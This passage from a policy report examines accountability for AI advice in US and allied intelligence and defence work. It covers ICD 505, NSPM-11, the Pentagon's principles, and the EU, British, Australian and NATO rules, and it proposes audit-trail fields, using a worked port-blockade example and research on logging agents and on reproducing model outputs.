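Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to free public AI that an agency has left unmodified, uses lawfully and obtains on the same terms as everyone else. So the audit and registry rules don't cover an analyst who pastes a newspaper article into a free chatbot. The directive also exempts trials of a product that an agency is considering buying, as long as nobody uses it in operations.

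The last exemption covers AI that a parent department supplies, as long as staff don't use it for intelligence and it doesn't run on intelligence networks. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the Pentagon, so ICD 505 doesn't apply when one of its employees writes a leave request on GenAI.mil, but it does apply when an employee drafts an intelligence assessment there.

Agencies may also waive the "minimum risk management practices" that ICD 505 adopted from Biden's policy. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days and keep an inventory of waivers, and ODNI's civil liberties officer can see them. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. The waiver power doesn't cover the audit, registry, traceability or notice clauses, but agencies still have considerable discretion because of the phrase "maximum extent practicable" and the security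 exception to the notice rule.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Biden's policy was NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses of AI and listed others as high-impact, which agencies had to assess, test and keep under human oversight. One ban dealt directly with advice, prohibiting agencies from issuing an intelligence report based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader.

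On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The accountability pillar forbids national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Their use of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met".

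"These obligations" refers to the ones about speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A mistranslated call that leaves sixty people trapped in an embassy breaches none of them. The accuracy of advice falls under the assurance pillar, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable but doesn't name anyone who must answer for failures. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes accountability as a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier, so in Bovens's terms the forum is the actor's own superior. The memorandum also doesn't create any right enforceable in court.

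NSPM-11 does not require anyone to log the use of AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct the system. In practice, monitoring usually produces records, but nobody has to keep them for an investigator. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing malfunctions, but never uses the term again. The only written reports it requires from agency heads are about exceptions to its contracting rules.

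The memorandum's rules about companies are its most forceful part. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their people depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

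Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both connect these clauses to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contractual limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

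If the approval rule requires a supplier to get permission for every material change, the permissions will form a dated list of model versions, which would be very useful to an inquiry into the embassy case. However, NSPM-11 doesn't define a material change or oblige suppliers to report faults. If the translation company discovered the confusion between days and weeks, it might have to wait for approval before fixing the software, and only its contract would determine whether it had to warn the service about calls it had already mistranslated.

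Much of the detail was to come later. By 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, the Pentagon had to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and the government had to issue a classified annex. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had the same deadline to issue a policy for governing AI on intelligence and military systems, including "reporting requirements". Trump had only just re-established that committee (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). Other tasks were due by 3 October, including a training curriculum, standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Agency heads must then bring their own rules into line and review them every year.

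The governance policy matters most for accountability. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to keep it as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 guidance for civilian AI. That guidance requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. For high-impact uses, it also requires tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight. If the drafters copied those parts, they would restore much of what NSM-25 had required.

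### What is left of ICD 505

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. The phrase clearly covers the companion framework, but it is less clear whether it covers ICD 505, which was written to advance NSM-25's goals and borrows its risk rules. ICD 505's legal authority comes from the National Security Act, a later intelligence statute and a 1981 executive order, none of which NSPM-11 repeals. The president also told agencies to update their policies once the new guidance was out, which would make little sense if every policy connected to NSM-25 had lapsed on 5 June. ICD 505 therefore probably remains in force, but with gaps where it relies on NSM-25's risk rules.

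ICD 505's clauses on audits, provenance, the registry, traceability, notice and personal responsibility don't depend on NSM-25, but its risk management requirements do. Agencies must carry out impact assessments "consistent with" NSM-25, and the intelligence community's risk framework must include, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in NSM-25 and its companion. Neither document is still in force. The chief AI officer had the power to add restrictions, so some safeguards may survive in internal guidance. Free public AI is the most affected, because the risk framework was the only part of ICD 505 that applied to it.

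ODNI's only public changes to ICD 505 take account of Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and gender. The amended text still cites NSM-25, and there is no public sign of a revision since NSPM-11. ICD 505 appears in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* and in FAS's list of the same name, which marks some other directives as withdrawn. Both lists are undated, and the latest change in the FAS list is from March 2025, so they are weak evidence of the directive's current status. A replacement may be on the way. In March 2026, before NSPM-11, ODNI was already drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

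Congress has put some duties into law, so a presidential memorandum cannot revoke them. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) gives each agency's chief AI officer a statutory title and requires agency heads to track and evaluate how their AI performs. The evaluation must cover safety, lawfulness, transparency and accountability, among other things. Like the audit clause of ICD 505, this requirement produces evidence about a system in general, not about a particular piece of advice.

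The 2025 law mentions a community-wide chief AI officer but doesn't create the post, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone held it. If nobody does, ICD 505 has no accountable official to receive the waivers or decide what the registry contains. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, makes the appointment. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Trump had also chosen Clayton to lead a new federal task force on AI.

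Bills in both houses of Congress would fill some of the gaps. The House Intelligence Committee's bill would write the community-wide post into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would put the analytic standards of ICD 203 into law and require labels on AI output that informs lethal targeting, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would also require the director to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before deployment. But it would abolish the chief data officer, who sets the standards for documenting training data under ICD 505.

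The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would also order a review of every intelligence workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. The director would have to report which AI tools the agencies use, whether a person must review their output before it goes out, and what users learn about a tool's limits, such as the cutoff date of its training data and the databases it can't reach. An analyst would want to know these limits before relying on an answer.

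### How supporters and critics read NSPM-11

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, gives the most developed defence of the memorandum. Nguyen notes that the government depends on models it didn't build and cannot easily replace. Its leverage is in contracts, so Nguyen thinks it makes sense to put the requirements for reliability and control there and have the agencies do their own testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring also expects the four pillars to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the updated military policies and the hiring of technical staff (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

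Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the policy, since experts from both parties have long argued that commanders should answer for the AI they use. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. A system of human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect outside checks, and in his view the administration has treated executive power as unlimited throughout its term.

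In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how. EPIC contrasts this with NSM-25, which came with a framework of banned uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. It also notes that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the constitution protects non-citizens in the country as well. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

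Horowitz is right that the principle of human responsibility has changed little. ICD 505 already made intelligence staff accountable in similar words. But EPIC is right about the specific rules, because on the day Trump signed NSPM-11, presidential policy lost the duty to warn readers about reports based solely on AI. Only ICD 505's looser notice clause remained. Whether that loss lasts depends on the governance policy. Nguyen supports the memorandum but concedes that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and wants Congress to write the accountability mechanisms into law.

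### The Pentagon's principles and the 2026 strategy

ICD 505 applies only to the intelligence community. In the embassy case, it would cover the translation and the assessment, but a defence staff's planning tool would come under Pentagon rules. Those rules are based on five ethical principles that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

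The "traceable" principle concerns how developers built a system and does not require an audit trail of its recommendations. It requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A planning tool could have a complete file on its design and training data but no record of why it ranked "keep everyone" first on a particular morning.

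The Pentagon turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI, with 64 "lines of effort" in a 2022 plan. Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees the programme, while the military services and defence agencies do most of the work. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing or hiring people to lead it.

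GAO found that problems with collaboration and staffing hamper the chief officer's work. The various parts of the department are supposed to settle Responsible AI issues in a shared forum, and GAO recommends defining who does what in it and how often it meets. It also recommends addressing the programme's workforce needs. It suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, probably because the department has been slow to act on them.

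The oversight office, which is responsible for checking AI, has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing new technology.

In February 2026, the department counted 378 AI use cases, meaning specific scenarios in which it uses AI. One use case may cover thousands of the agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil, so an investigator can't learn from the list which agent a planner consulted, or whether anyone besides its maker had tested it.

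The defence secretary's January 2026 strategy emphasises speed. It calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, sets new development timelines and aims to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release. It also changes the meaning of Responsible AI, which, in GAO's summary, now includes using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The new emphasis is on removing a constraint on people, whereas the 2020 "responsible" principle was about them exercising judgement and care.

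The 2020 principles remain part of Pentagon guidance, and the department's strategy documents still leave decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It is therefore fairly clear who would answer for the order to keep the embassy open, but much less clear who would answer for a planning tool that never listed the hotel by the airport.

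### Australia, Britain, NATO and the European Union

Australia has some of the clearest rules about naming responsible officials, but they don't bind the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, which may adopt parts of them voluntarily. Since September 2024, its policy on AI in government has required each agency it covers to designate accountable officials and publish a statement about its use of AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, also requires an accountable owner for each use within its scope and an internal register of those uses. With such a register, an investigator could find the owner of the embassy's search tool in minutes.

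In 2021, Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a research report that organises the subject around five topics. One is traceability, which covers how people record what the AI does. This is much closer to an audit trail than the Pentagon's use of the same word, but the report is not official policy.

The British Ministry of Defence has binding internal rules. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, was published in November 2024 and covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess and document ethical risks throughout a system's life, and ministers decide on the gravest. In one respect this is stronger than the American arrangement, because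 a named officer outside the project team must examine the risk before anything goes wrong. But JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry checks its own compliance, and the policy doesn't cover MI6, MI5 or GCHQ.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. One requires that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability", and another covers explainability and traceability. A review board set up in 2022 helps members apply them. The principles don't specify who must be responsible or what anyone must record, which is normal for a text that some thirty governments had to accept. This vagueness has mattered more since NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, because a recommendation can now pass through officers from several countries who follow different national rules.

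The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit logging duty. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An equivalent log for the embassy's search tool would show the question, the archive, the retrieved call and the name of the analyst who accepted the answer.

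The EU AI Act does not require intelligence services to keep logs, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a company that sells the same high-risk product to police forces and to an army must build logging into the police version. The army will probably get the feature too, but the Act does not require it to turn logging on or keep the results. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

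| Rule | Who must log | Who must be named | Who checks | Covers national security advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 505 | Nobody explicitly, but agencies must make AI auditable and keep data traceable where practicable | A chief AI officer in each agency and one for the whole community | The agency itself; ODNI's civil liberties officer can see waivers | Yes, for US intelligence agencies |
| NSPM-11 | Nobody | Nobody new; commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable | Superiors in the chain of command; White House advisers receive reports of contract exceptions | Yes |
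| Section 6602 | Nobody, but agency heads must track and evaluate performance | A chief AI officer in each agency | The section names no outside checker | Yes, for US intelligence agencies |
| Pentagon principles and 2022 plan | Nobody for individual uses; developers document design and data sources | Responsible AI leads in the services and agencies | The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer; GAO at Congress's request | Yes, for the US military |
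| Australian government policy | Agencies keep a register of uses | Accountable officials, and an owner for each use in scope | The agency itself, with a public statement | No, defence and intelligence are exempt |
| JSP 936 | Project teams document risks throughout a system's life | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main defence organisation | The ministry, and ministers for the gravest risks | Yes, for British defence but not MI6, MI5 or GCHQ |
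| NATO principles | Nobody specific | Nobody specific | Member states, with help from a review board | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems, who keep logs for at least six months | The people assigned to oversee the system | National market surveillance authorities | No, if the use is exclusively for national security or defence |

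## What an audit trail of AI advice has to record

Because ICD 505 doesn't specify what an AI system must log, each agency has to design the record itself. The table below lists the fields an investigator would need a year or more later.

### The fields

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| User and role | Who asked, and did they have the training and clearance to use the tool for this? |
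| Time | Had a particular report arrived when the system answered? |
| Request | What were the analyst's exact words? |
| Hidden instructions | Did the service or the supplier steer the answer in a way the analyst couldn't see? |
| Documents retrieved, with versions | Which text went into the model, and which reports missed the cut? |
| Tool calls | Which other databases or programs did the system use, and did any of them fail? |
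| Model and configuration | Which model and settings produced the answer, and who else was relying on them? |
| Output | What did the answer say, word for word? |
| Warnings shown | What could the analyst have known about the answer's weaknesses? |
| Human edits | Which words came from the machine and which from people? |
| Approval | Who took responsibility, and for which version of the text? |
| Recipients | Who may have relied on the advice, and whom must the service tell if it was wrong? |

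A name used to be enough for the user field, but an AI agent often logs in to a database with its own account. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that such machine accounts outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. If a database's log contains only "search-agent-6", nobody can tell which analyst was behind the query, so the entry needs to identify both the account and the person.

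Hidden instructions are text that the service or the supplier adds to every request, usually without showing it to the user. They set things like the length and format of an answer. A developer who adds "be decisive" could make every assessment in the service sound more confident without any analyst knowing why.

A title and serial number are enough to find a report, but they don't establish its wording when the AI system retrieved it. This was the problem with the retranslated phone call in the embassy case. The log has to keep the retrieved text or point to an archive that never overwrites old versions.

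An empty warnings field can mean either that the system checked the answer and found no problem or that no check ran. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that addresses this ambiguity by recording every decision a filter makes, including decisions to let an answer through, along with the rule, the evidence and the outcome.

### A worked example: the port

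Suppose that on 14 July an analyst on an intelligence service's naval desk asks whether a foreign navy is preparing one of its ports for a blockade. The system answers "likely (70%)" and cites four reports. Report A describes satellite images of mine-laying ships at new berths, and B is an intercepted order for fuel. C is a machine translation of a notice closing the harbour to fishing boats, and D is a newspaper article about that notice. A full log would look something like this:

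| Time | Event | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:03 | Request | Analyst 4471, naval desk: "Is the navy preparing the port for a blockade?" |
| 09:12:03 | Hidden instructions | Version 12, in full. They include "give one likelihood with a percentage" and "cite no more than four reports" |
| 09:12:04 | Search | Six passages, ranked A to F, with the text and version number of each |
| 09:12:15 | Tool call | Query to the shipping database for arrivals since 1 June. No reply after ten seconds |
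| 09:12:16 | Model run | Deployment 38, model name and version, supplier, temperature 0.7 |
| 09:12:21 | Output | "It is likely (70%) that the navy is preparing the port to support a blockade", citing A, B, C and D |
| 09:12:21 | Checks and warnings | Citation check passed. Warning on screen: "Report C is a machine translation" |
| 09:14:40 | Sources opened | Analyst opens A and B |
| 09:24:10 | Copy | Analyst copies the answer into draft note 212, with the answer's reference number |
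| 09:41:55 | Edit | Analyst deletes "(70%)" |
| 10:05:30 | Approval | Head of the naval desk approves version 3 of note 212 |
| 10:20:00 | Recipients | Briefing note 212 goes to fleet headquarters and the foreign ministry |

Fleet headquarters sends two frigates to the area. No blockade has occurred by late August, when the mine-layers go home, and the admiral wants to know what went wrong. Possibly nothing did, since a 70 per cent chance is not a certainty, but the log contains several things for an investigator to look into.

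The answer doesn't mention Report E, an old report that the navy holds an exercise at this port every summer. The search ranked E fifth, so it went into the model, but the hidden instructions allowed only four citations. E may be missing from the answer because of that limit or because the model gave it no weight. The log can't be used to determine which, because it records the order of events and not their causes.

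The shipping database didn't respond, and nothing on the screen showed the analyst that it hadn't. This is a fault in the tool, but an investigator without the tool-call entry would probably have blamed the analyst for neglecting the shipping data.

The analyst deleted the percentage. "Likely" covers anything from 55 to 80 per cent on the ICD 203 scale, so headquarters may have read the note as a firmer judgement than the system produced. An investigator with only the note might have assumed the software never produced a number.

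The audit trail also has to record the exact wording of the request. A port "preparing for a blockade" could be getting ready to enforce one or stocking up to withstand one. The model interpreted the phrase as enforcing a blockade, but the fuel order would fit either reading.

### The slower records behind the tool

Every entry from that morning belongs to deployment 38, meaning one particular installation of one model with its settings. With that number, an investigator can look up records that change only every few weeks or months. Suppose they contain the following:

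- On 3 February, a review board approved deployment 38 for searching and summarising reports. It excluded estimates of likelihood, because events that the system rated at 70 per cent in tests had happened only about half the time.
- On 10 May, during a crisis, the head of analysis waived that restriction for the naval desk until 30 June.
- On 2 July, the supplier replaced the model with a newer version, and nobody repeated the tests.

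So on 14 July the naval desk was relying on an expired waiver and an untested model. The investigator couldn't have learned either fact from that morning's log, however detailed it was.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) describes a design for recording human decisions alongside technical events. It has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run, a new deployment or a changed setting. People add entries for approvals, waivers of a standard control, and attestations (formal statements, for example that a licence covers the training data). Each of these entries names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions.

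The store layer is a file to which software can only add entries, and any later changes can be detected. In the use layer, auditors filter the file by model, dataset or deployment to get a timeline, compare two versions of a system, or export the entries they need. This works because all entries share the same few core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details. The designers suggest that some sectors could add stricter rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

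Ojewale and colleagues also built part of the design as an open-source Python library. It plugs into widely used software for training models and running web services, and it includes tools that prompt managers for the details of an approval or waiver and check the log file for alterations. They provide a sample log but report no trial in a working organisation, and their two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are hypothetical. The library is decent evidence that such a trail is easy to build, but it is unknown whether busy managers would fill in the reasons honestly.

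For each use of a model, the library stores hashes of the request and the answer, with at most a short preview, which would be a mistake for intelligence work. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does, so it can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little raw text as possible to protect privacy, which is sensible for a bank's customers. But an investigator of the port note needs the actual words of the answer, so an intelligence service has to keep them and restrict who can read them.

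### Agents that take hundreds of steps

The port question took one search and one failed query. An agent with the same question might work for an hour and take 300 steps, searching several archives, translating what it finds, handing the ship-counting to a second agent, and drafting and revising an answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the January design covers the life of a model (training, deployment, monitoring) but not the steps an agent takes to answer a question.

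Nian and colleagues say an auditor of an agent must be able to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the agent complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, regardless of how many events it contains. Suppose a service requires a linguist to check any machine translation before an assessment relies on it. If the log has no field for that check, an auditor can't use it to tell whether the service followed its own rule. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, where they find that a detailed log isn't necessarily sufficient evidence.

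Failed attempts are among the things audit trails most often leave out. Suppose an agent requests last week's satellite images, is denied access because of their classification, and then uses public images from May. A log of successful steps would contain only the May images, and the agent would seem to have ignored the better ones. Nian and colleagues found that current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

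A recent scheme built for agents is the Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe and test. It sits between the agent and its tools and stores eight things about each action:

1. the action that the model proposed
2. the rules that software checked it against, and the verdicts
3. any human approval, including what the approver saw on the screen
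4. the command that actually ran
5. the result
6. the documents and earlier results that the agent drew on
7. the versions of the agent's code and tools
8. who delegated the task, and with what authority

Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran is useful because a filter or a person may have changed the action in between. Fields 6 and 8 let an investigator trace a claim back through many steps and across several agents. They may also be the hardest to maintain, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes links of this kind as the most resource-intensive part of a log to record and query at scale.

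Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python. They ran it mainly on simulated workloads of up to 10,000 actions, and on five real traces from a coding agent, totaling 38 actions. In the simulations, recording an action took a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. At that rate, the log of a 300-step agent would be about 150 kilobytes, not counting the full text of the documents it read. The time and storage required are therefore poor reasons not to log individual steps.

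The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the evidence. In an ordinary log, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the right one. The result is limited because they wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared their system with a plain log rather than a mature product. Named fields still have a real advantage over free text, and it would matter more in an inquiry with thousands of entries.

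The recorder can't log an action that doesn't pass through it. If a developer gives the agent a direct connection to an archive, the agent's searches of that archive leave no entry, and nobody can tell from the log that any are missing.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record it, including the plans that an agent considered and rejected. The Singapore position seems better for advice, because an investigator of the embassy case would want to know whether the planning tool had considered the hotel by the airport. Written reasoning may not reveal the real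 cause of an answer, but it is still part of what the system produced.

The same document divides responsibility for logging among three parties. Developers build the logging, the organisations that use an agent configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. On a platform like Maven, where one company makes the platform and another makes the model, the contracts have to specify who does what.

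### When text leaves the system

The last four rows of the port log can be completed only if the analyst's word processor, the approval system and the distribution list all record the same reference number as the AI tool. More often, staff copy a paragraph into an email or a slide, and the log ends there. Nian and colleagues describe this as a normal feature of how people use agents, because copying a text removes the information about where it came from. The problem is worse when text moves between networks of different classification, since an analyst may have to retype it.

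Suppose the head of the naval desk pastes the port judgement into a slide for the weekly briefing. An admiral's aide copies the slide into a planning document but leaves out the word "likely", and someone at headquarters feeds that document into a different AI tool, which cites it as a report. An investigator starting from the last document has no reference number to follow, and one starting from the log can see that 40 people received note 212 but not that the planners used it.

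A service can reduce the gap by having staff draft inside the recorded system, by logging each copy or export, and by attaching a reference number that stays with the text when it is pasted. If these measures fail, an investigator can search the stored outputs for the same sentence, but this works only if nobody has reworded it.

Nian and colleagues report a method that hides the origin of text in the text itself. It slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a secret pattern, so that someone with the key can work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent names, the figure fell to between 22 and 24 per cent, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. An inquiry could use such a result as a lead, but it would be far too weak to support a finding against anyone.

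### Why asking again may give a different answer

An investigator who checks the port answer by asking the system the same question again might get a different result, for several reasons.

The simplest is the random choice of each word-fragment. The probabilities come from scores, *z*, that the model gives the candidates, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours the highest score:

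*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the software is choosing between two possible next words, "likely" with a score of 2 and "possible" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "likely" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at 0 it always picks the word with the higher score. The software uses a stream of random numbers to pick, and a number called the seed determines the stream. An investigator who has the seed and the temperature should in theory be able to reproduce the picks.

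In practice, even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

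The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The wording of an analyst's answer can therefore depend on how many colleagues were using the system at the time, which analysts would not think to record.

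Tiny rounding errors can change which word a model picks next when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. They ran the same maths problems at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the 16-bit numbers that most systems use, over 90 per cent of one model's answers differed at some point between setups. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2 per cent did, but the model needed about twice the memory and time.

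The test of model consistency closest to intelligence work comes from medical regulation. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, each through two suppliers' services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each deployment judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, giving a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their label on at least one prompt. In the least stable deployment, two runs of the same prompt had about a 14 per cent chance of getting different labels.

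Citations changed more often than labels. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts but cited different passages on 23. In the port case, a rerun might well return "likely" again but cite reports A, B, E and F, and an investigator would be wrong to treat those four as the basis of the original answer.

Much of this variation is ordinary randomness, because eight of the deployments didn't allow a temperature of 0 and the setting had no effect on four others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at 0, but its labels still changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, then changed one or two overnight under the same model name. So a log that contains only the model's name doesn't fully identify what produced the answer.

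Other results are more reassuring. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five hosted models chose between two options on 50 questions, twice each. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so 96 per cent of the time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which over 98 per cent of the fragments matched when researchers regenerated a text with fixed settings. Short choices seem fairly stable, but 2 per cent of a 300-fragment answer is six fragments, and a change to one can turn "likely" into "unlikely".

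AI agents can vary in the steps they take as well as the answers they give. In a test of compliance decisions described in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the model Sonnet repeated its decision in 41 of 50 cases, but used its tools in the same order in only 22. Another model, Qwen, repeated both its decision and its order of tool use in all 50.

The search step can also return different documents when the archive hasn't changed. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a test of a common kind of fast vector search on 1,060 artificial documents. The researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each, and the set of documents returned varied between runs for 80 per cent of the queries. On average, the sets overlapped by 61 per cent. A real archive also changes between the answer and the inquiry.

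Finally, if an inquiry opens two years after the advice was given, nobody in the government may be able to run the model. Suppliers retire old versions, and a government can drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### What to keep for a rerun and for a reconstruction

An organisation that runs its own model can make exact reruns possible. Thinking Machines changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the sums, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the changed software took 42 seconds instead of 26. A year later, Suzuki used the same approach with an openly available model on a single machine, and all 700 answers matched to the last character. The approach added 18 per cent to the running time when several users sent requests at once. Suzuki also made the text extraction and the search repeatable, but the outputs still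 changed on a different type of chip.

A reconstruction is less ambitious than a rerun, because the investigator works out what happened from the log without running the model again. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes this approach with a safety-analysis tool, because suppliers don't guarantee identical output even when a customer fixes the settings. The tool records its own version, the model, the temperature, the seed and a hash of every prompt and response. It keeps the full text only if the user asks for it, but an intelligence service should keep the full text by default.

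| What to keep | For an exact rerun | For a reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model file itself, or continued access to an unchanged copy | Its name, version and supplier, and the service it ran on |
| Input | Every character, including hidden instructions | The same |
| Documents | The retrieved passages, plus a frozen copy of the archive and index to repeat the search | The retrieved passages |
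| Tool calls | The original replies, to feed back in | The original replies and failures |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, number format, and the version and scheduling settings of the serving software | The settings that the service chose |
| Hardware | The same type of chip | Nothing |
| Output | The original text, for comparison | The original text |
| People | Nothing | Warnings shown, edits, approval and recipients |

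A reconstruction is enough for most questions about accountability, and it can show things that a perfect rerun cannot. Rerunning the port answer would reproduce "likely (70%)" but would not show the missing warning, the deleted percentage or the expired waiver.

Investigators would use a rerun mainly to test what would have happened under different conditions, such as without report C or without the limit of four citations. Even when a rerun can't be exact, they can learn from repeating it many times. If 48 of 50 runs of the original model produce "likely", the analyst got its usual answer. If only 20 do, the answer was partly luck, and the service should ask why the tool gave only one answer. Reruns require the original model, so a service that wants them has to negotiate for a lasting copy before it signs the contract.

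## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and available

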